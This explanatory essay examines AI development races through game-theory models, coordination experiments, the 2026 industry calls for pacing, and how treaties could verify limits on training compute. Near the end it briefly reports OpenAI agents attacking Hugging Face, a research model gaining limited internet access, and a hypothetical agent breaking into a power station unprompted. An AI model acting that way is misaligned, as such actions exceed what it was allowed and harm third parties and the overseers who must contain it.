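Roussel and colleagues conclude that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing as people judge the dangers to be greater. Two of them, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so they deserve credit for describing the room as limited.

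Companies may be further from the assurance game than states are, because they also expect to sell the next model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) even though reaching it has negative expected value. Competition can also slow firms down. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms sometimes rush to gain the advantage of releasing first, and sometimes wait so that their rivals try the dangerous technology before they do.

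Different developers may well be playing different games. One that considers AI easy to control gets 5 from racing alone, while one that considers it hard gets 3. Unfortunately, the first will race, and the second will race too if it knows this.

### A model of the race

In these games a developer either races or does not, but a real developer can cut corners by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

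A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is simplest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Teams therefore choose s = µ/(en), where the two effects balance, or complete safety if that value exceeds 1. Adding teams makes each one more reckless, partly because each is less likely to win, so its own safety cuts are less likely to cause a disaster.

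The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

With five teams that don't know their positions in the race, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Knowing their positions raises the risk because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team without that knowledge settles for an average level of caution.

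Adding teams lowers the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with corner-cutting, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

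Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams. Their model is a weak basis for concluding that AI companies should keep secrets from one another, because its teams choose once and cannot respond to rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and secrecy has the opposite effect.

In this second model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing together if the risk from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at full speed. For example, if safety research moves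 at half of top speed and profits would grow by 20% a year, the firms do better by keeping pace if the effective disaster risk from racing exceeds about 10% a year.

The firms tolerate such a high risk because they care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, though even then a firm might be tempted to pull ahead. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (an outcome that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone) and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint can last, and at high risk only restraint can. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest systems for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Faster safety research helps, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost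 as fast as development.

### How people play games like these

In the assurance game, people who trust each other enough should hold back. Experimenters have tested this, mostly with climate change in mind.

In an experiment published in 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each could anonymously pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, everyone had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

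Paying a fair share of €20 left a student with €20 for certain if the group reached its target. At the 10% risk, a student who expected the group to fail did better to pay nothing and keep €36 on average, and unsurprisingly none of the ten groups reached the target. At 50%, both options left €20 on average, and one group in ten succeeded. At 90%, paying nothing left only €4 on average, yet five of the ten groups still failed. These students had a strong financial reason to cooperate, knew exactly how much they needed to raise, and could see their progress after each round.

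The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked in 2012 what happens when people do not know the threshold for disaster. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student ten chips that cost 10 cents to contribute and ten that cost €1. Every contributed chip paid each group member 5 cents. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before playing, the students could propose a target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

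Some groups knew that the target was 150 chips. A student whose chip would complete the 150 would save €1 by holding it back but lose €15. Other groups knew only that the target was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Above 100, one more chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the student who contributed it. Including the usual 5 cents, a chip that cost €1 was worth 20 cents to the student and €2 to the whole group, so uncertainty about the target had turned an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

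The students behaved accordingly. Groups that knew the target generally met it, while cooperation collapsed in groups that did not know it. When the target was known, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not cause such a collapse. A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that other experiments have also found that catastrophe is all but guaranteed when the threshold is uncertain, although groups still cooperate more than when there is no threshold.

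This is bad news for AI, because nobody knows which model will be the first that people cannot control. A company can believe that continued development will eventually produce such a model and still reason that its next one is unlikely to be it. Governments could agree on a substitute limit, such as Aguirre's cap on computing power or Osogami's limit on how many actions an agent may take. But a company that crossed it would face only the consequences the other parties imposed, rather than the automatic loss that followed in the laboratory.

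Talking may help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another game about a shared risk, in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt about the game and its prospects. Talking did not change the behavior of determined free riders, but it kept cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind. This is mildly encouraging, because the leaders of AI companies talk a great deal, but one determined free rider could do far more damage among six AI companies than in a climate fund.

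Experiments on AI races themselves are new. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who got furthest won a prize. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

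The researchers had registered their predictions beforehand, and these failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In one version of the analysis, when a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

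This is roughly what one would expect from frightened competitors, but Fernández Domingos and Han found it only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not establish cause. Their game also leaves out the danger to everyone else, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. In any single round, each player earned more if both were unsafe than if both were safe.

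How far these results apply to AI companies and states is uncertain. The students in the climate games had no lawyers or shareholders, could not inspect one another's books, and stood to lose less than the price of a good dinner. A company that will face the same rivals for years has more to gain from a reputation for keeping its word, but it also has much more to gain from winning. The percentages from these games are therefore no guide to how often companies would cooperate. The games are better evidence that a group can understand a danger and still fail to protect itself, because students who understood the rules and had little to gain by cheating often failed.

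### Whether competition will decide

Developers may race even though almost all of them would rather not. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls such an outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die. After thousands of years almost everyone was a farmer, though no one had ever been able to choose this for the world.

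Competition might not decide the future if one of three conditions held:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people dislike.
- States or other parties could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a government over them.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. Distance did this for some islanders, who went on hunting and gathering because no farmers could reach them.

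Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their future without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, and uses this to set a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Someone who puts the chance of no world government at 90%, of no strong coordination in that case at 70%, and of no strong defensive advantage if both are absent at 60% must put the chance of an evolutionary future at about 38% or more. Anyone who thinks that extinction or an AI takeover may come first would need to scale the result down. The percentages are illustrative, and Assadi wants only to show that it takes a lot of confidence to dismiss the possibility.

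The bound is only as reliable as the claim that one of the conditions is necessary, and there is some evidence against that claim. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive, but they have not suffered much for it so far. Assadi replies that modern wealth leaves room for such choices, and that technology changes too fast for competition to weed out the losers. Both of these may change. The reply is reasonable for the next ten thousand years but much less so for the next five, because AI companies will still have plenty of money to spend on caution if they want to.

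Coordination has also worked without a world government. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed in the 1970s to limit licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They policed the system themselves. Assadi also cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums and lose them if they break it. In the game at the start of this section, a developer that had to forfeit 2 points for racing alone would get 3 instead of 5, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Somebody would still have to hold the deposits and judge whether a developer had cheated.

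### Whether a few people could stop

In *An easy coordination problem?*, a short post consisting mostly of questions, Katja Grace (2026) points out that the leaders of AI companies can telephone one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all say that AI may endanger humanity, and all are rich, clever and well connected. Grace asks whether a pause would really not happen if they talked it over and decided to pause together. They would also need the leader of China, and she asks what exactly the obstacle is there. He might refuse to talk to them, or they might have nothing he wants, but she thinks somebody ought to find out. She does not feel that the company leaders are "bringing their A game to this".

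The post is a good corrective for people who think the phrase "arms race" settles the matter. But in the assurance game, the four executives and one head of state would each need about 90% trust in each of the others, and some of them seem to trust each other far less than that.

Several readers replied that executives have less power than Grace supposes. Investors and boards give them power on the understanding that they will build better AI, and might soon replace an executive who announced an indefinite halt. Musk owns more of the companies he runs, so he is freer in the short run, but he still needs capital. The sums involved are large. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI.

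Others doubted that the executives want a pause. An executive who thinks their own company can make AI safe has less reason to stop, and if they also think a rival cannot, they have a reason to hurry. Or suppose two companies could either split the world's resources equally or race. If they race, each has a 49% chance of taking everything, and there is a 2% chance that the world is destroyed. Each company's expected share is then 49%, slightly less than the 50% it could have for certain. Only somebody who valued the second half of the world more than the first would race, but it is not absurd to worry that the people who rise to the top of such companies are like that.

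Antitrust law may be a further obstacle, because authorities tend to scrutinize competitors who agree to hold back a product, whatever their motive. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of such scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly do good. Companies therefore cannot simply arrange a pause among themselves. This does not refute Grace, because a government that wanted a pause could presumably grant an exemption.

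### The calls and pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, some of the people Grace named began to do a little of what she had suggested. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had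 helped shape its wording.

In September Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Within five months of Grace's post, all four executives on her list had publicly supported slowing down. This is evidence that rivals in a race can agree on what they want.

A company's support for a general slowdown tells us little about which game it is in. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it would sign a call for everybody to slow down, then race if it thought it could get away with it. To tell whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, we would need to see whether they accept something that makes cheating difficult, such as inspectors with access to their unreleased models.

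In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be using the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

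The charge may be partly right and still not be a reason to reject the plan. Companies can want a rule both because it makes everyone safer and because it suits them. It would be more useful to ask which companies each part of the plan burdens. Mandatory assessments and tests cost a small newcomer proportionately more than they cost Anthropic. But the waiting period would mostly hold back the leading company, since it applies to companies with a much stronger model than before.

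Anthropic's critics made nearly the opposite complaint. In February the company had dropped its commitment to pause even if others did not. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the dropped commitment and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. A developer in either game would drop a one-sided promise while calling for a mutual one, hypocritical as that looks, because the lone restrainer gets 0 in both. Dropping the promise still does harm, because a company that keeps one to its own disadvantage when nobody else has made one gives its rivals some reason to trust it, and developers in an assurance game have too little trust in each other.

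OpenAI paused on its own for short periods. Altman said in July that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

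These pauses disprove the strongest version of the claim that no company can stop alone and remain competitive. OpenAI stopped for eleven days during a fierce race and is still in it. But it stopped because its own containment had failed, a danger that a company has reason to address whatever its rivals do, and it resumed after making repairs. Waiting a year for safety research to catch up would be different, because the company would have to watch its competitors release one model after another unless it could check that they were waiting too.

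## What agreements between states can bind and verify

A company may be willing to delay its autonomous AI agents if its rivals do the same, but it needs someone to check that they do. States can arrange these checks by treaty, and they can punish violators, which a company can hardly do to its competitors. Some people think such treaties are pointless because nobody can choose which technologies the world ends up with.

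### The case that nobody steers

Three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, give a blunt version of this view. People like to picture humanity as a ship's captain, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare it to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it will reach the valley floor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

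1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one, whoever else holds back.
3. If a technology gives its users a large, quick advantage that nothing else provides, competition makes people adopt it and bans fail.
4. AI agents that replace workers entirely will give such an advantage.
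5. So people will build them, whatever anyone decides now.

The evidence for step 2 is that separate inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

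For step 3 they point to failed bans. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They don't count restrictions on nuclear power as evidence of control, because coal and gas are close substitutes. Nuclear weapons have no close substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

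Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor's restraint makes little difference. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. But Bell and Gray had no agreement, enforced by inspections, not to develop the telephone, so their case isn't evidence of what such an agreement would have done. The argument against treaties therefore depends almost entirely on step 3.

Luke Drago, who runs a start-up that builds AI meant to assist people instead of replacing them, replied three weeks later in *Technocalvinism*. He denies that societies always adopt what is useful. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, and the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them to anything. These examples are not very reassuring, since nobody was investing heavily in carts, as investors now are in AI. A better example is solar and wind power, which governments subsidised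 for years until it could match fossil fuels on price.

Drago also complains that nothing could refute Mechanize's claim. If people do without a technology, Mechanize can say that the technology never offered a decisive advantage, or that people have not held out for long enough. Drago is partly right. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but discount it because it became feasible only a generation ago and its benefits would take decades to arrive. That may well explain cloning, but to make their claim testable they would need to specify in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be before restraint becomes impossible.

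Even if the essay is right about what people will eventually invent, it leaves open when and in what form. It acknowledges that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. The people affected would care a good deal whether a technology arrived this year or in thirty years, and whether its use was controlled. Whether an AI agent waits for its user's approval before spending money is also a question of form, and no law of economics obviously settles it. Kulveit, another critic of the essay, adds that humanity's ability to coordinate could itself change.

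### Four attempts at restraint

States have tried to restrain several technologies by agreement, with very mixed results.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their CFC production and use by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed at the start, and every UN member eventually joined. Countries had an incentive to join because parties stopped trading in the chemicals with non-parties and a fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories.

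Governments report their own production, imports and exports each year, and these reports would be easy to falsify if nobody could measure the air. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. In 2019, another team traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol restricts. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 state by around 2040.

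Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five states that had tested one before 1967 may keep theirs but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the non-nuclear members, which declare their nuclear material for inspectors to count, seal and film. The agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

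This system could miss nuclear work that a state did not declare. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while its scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere, sometimes in other buildings of the same complex. The outside world learned how far they had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency has since gained wider rights to look for undeclared work, but only in states that accept an additional protocol.

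Most of the states able to build nuclear weapons have held back for over fifty years, even though the weapons give an enormous military advantage and have no close substitute. This counts against step 3, and against Barnett and colleagues' treatment of nuclear weapons as a failure of control. Nine states do have them, but President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s. Germany, Japan and many others could have built a bomb and have not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection gave several of them less need for one.

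The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every state has joined, but the treaty created no body to check compliance. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that served as official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it joined, it was setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect the plant. They began to learn the scale of the programme only when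 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without reliably catching cheats.

No worldwide ban exists on human cloning or on germline editing, which changes the genes that a child will pass on. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against cloning in 2005, with 34 states voting against it. A 1997 European treaty forbids germline changes and a protocol to it forbids cloning, but Britain and Germany never joined. Most of the restrictions come from national law. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it.

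Nobody inspects fertility clinics to check compliance with these agreements. In November 2018 a journalist found documents about a Chinese trial in a public registry, and the scientist in charge, He Jiankui, then announced that twin girls with edited genes had been born. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China added a specific offence to its criminal law. More than twenty years after Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human being. This restraint may not last, as an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to work on embryo editing.

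### Which of these AI resembles

Agreements seem to have worked better when there were few producers, when outsiders could observe the facilities or effects, and when a substitute made giving the thing up tolerable. The last row of the table covers training the most capable AI models.

| | Few producers? | Observable from outside? | Tolerable substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the air | Yes, other coolants | Almost complete phase-out |
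| Nuclear weapons | Yes, of enriched uranium and plutonium | Mostly | For some states, an ally's protection | Nine armed states |
| Biological weapons | No | No | For a few states, nuclear weapons | A vast secret programme in one member state |
| Cloned or edited babies | No | No | Yes, ordinary fertility treatment | Three known edited children, no known clone |
| Training the most capable AI | Yes, of chips | Only if the site is large | Doubtful | |

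Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and one of them doesn't fit. Many clinics have the equipment to edit embryos and nobody monitors them, yet the restraint has mostly held. Barnett and colleagues give the most likely reason, which is that countries have so little to gain. A few cloned citizens would not make a country richer or safer than its neighbours.

The ban on cloning was protected by how little there was to gain from cloning, whereas AI offers a great deal. Drago thinks people could develop substitutes, such as very capable systems for narrow scientific problems and tools that leave a human worker in charge. These may satisfy a hospital or a drug company, but they would not satisfy a government that wants the strongest military AI or a firm that wants to stop paying salaries.

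Chips make AI look more like nuclear weapons, because few companies can make the chips and large collections of them are hard to hide. But the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, unlike the amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb. A finished model is also more like a germ culture than a warhead, since anyone who obtains it can make more. An agreement would therefore have the best chance of working if it covered training, but that chance would decline as training required less computing.

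### Declaring and counting chips

Most proposals for an AI treaty set a limit on training computation and then try to find every chip that could be used to exceed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and divides the job into finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure that supervised chips are not used for anything forbidden.

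New chips are easier to track. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, states could halt production.

States would have to declare the chips they already had, and somebody would have to check the declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A hidden data centre could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips, which would still make it very large. Even when a chip's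 owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips.

Counting chips misses any that thieves or smugglers divert in transit, though they would have to divert chips many times to assemble anything big. It also leaves out ordinary gaming cards and processors, which nobody has shown to be harmless in large enough numbers.

### Finding data centres

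A building that holds 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the same amount of heat. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has a row of cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. AI researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to spot data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

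The cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip data centre looks like that on a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit the larger ones in a year or two, but the container's power use would not stand out from that of millions of ordinary businesses. Even a large, steady load might be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and an operator with private generators might not appear in the records.

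Whether this matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Another of the eight proposals sets the limit at 10²⁵, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁷. If each H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly 40% of its advertised speed, a secret data centre would reach these limits in the following times:

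| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

With a limit of 10²⁷, satellites could detect almost anyone able to break the treaty in a reasonable time, if they didn't try to hide. With a limit of 10²⁴, someone with a thousand chips in an ordinary building could break it in a month. The lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but is harder to enforce. As algorithms improve, states would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capabilities, gradually moving from the right of the table to the left, where violations are harder to detect.

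Sites are harder to detect when a state deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult at the upper end. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better than academics using public satellite images.

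### Inspecting the sites

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they have to stop chips from leaving and find out what the chips are doing. The first task is easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that goes in and out as highly feasible within two years. It cites as a precedent the START arms-control treaty, under which American inspectors spent years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking what came out. The fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be enough if both sides could see the footage.

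Inspectors can recognise a missile by sight, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering a user's question. They would therefore need to measure power use and network traffic, and have operators rerun a sample of their declared work to check that the results match. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also allows limits on the numerical precision of a chip's calculations, which help to distinguish AI from other work. If the treaty's technical body still can't tell what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

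Switching off is the fallback that makes the scheme credible, but it is expensive, and a company would much rather keep doing business while being inspected, without revealing its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some built into the chips, some attached outside them and some that rely on personnel, so that if a cheat got past one, another might still catch them. Much of this equipment doesn't yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust, because each would worry that the other had tampered with the sensors or was using them to spy.

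These checks would also do little about AI agents already in use. The Scher draft lets people keep running existing services such as current versions of ChatGPT, so a personal agent built on an existing model could still book flights or commit fraud. Inspectors could not recall models that people had already copied. The treaty would mostly limit how capable the next generation of agents could become, so it would address the worst dangers more than everyday ones.

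### Protecting people who talk

Hardware checks can miss a secret project, but the people working on it know about it. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends setting up secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, interviewing researchers, and watching for unusual hiring or chip rentals. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence even if a superior orders it, which would at least give engineers a statement from their own leader to cite.

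Whistleblowers might be the only way to discover a project that uses few chips, as research on better algorithms may, but small projects also have fewer people who might talk. Even the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which had tens of thousands of employees, ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, told the West what it was doing, and he had to leave the country to do so. A treaty can require a state to protect its whistleblowers, but a state that is secretly breaking the treaty has strong reason to break that promise as well.

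So no single method seems good enough, but a cheat would have to defeat several at once. A large secret project would run a real risk of discovery, because it would need a building that satellites might see, chips that auditors might notice were missing, and hundreds of staff who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what would happen to a state caught breaking them.

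### What exists at the end of 2026

No existing agreement resembles these drafts. The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to ensure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needed five ratifications to take effect and binds only states that ratify it, so the United States' signature in 2024 doesn't by itself oblige it to apply the rules. China took no part in the negotiations.

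The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks in some other way. The convention exempts national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Parties report to one another on what they have done and must set up domestic bodies to oversee compliance. There are no international inspectors or penalties, so a state that ignored the convention would face only questions at a meeting of the parties.

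The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publish an annual summary of the evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither body can bind states, so there are no violations to punish. Their value depends on whether governments come to accept a common account of the risks, as they largely did for the ozone layer after years of scientific work.

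The United States and China are the countries that matter most, but their talks have produced the least agreed text. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which largely agree, though the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and Beijing uses "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the steps were important. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

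A warning channel could be useful without binding anyone. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company breaks into a Chinese power station without instructions. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking them. A prompt warning from Washington might stop them from guessing wrong, but only if they believed it.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. Three days before the meeting, his government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

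Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a more definite result in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one sentence, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The governments have announced no inspections or penalties. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

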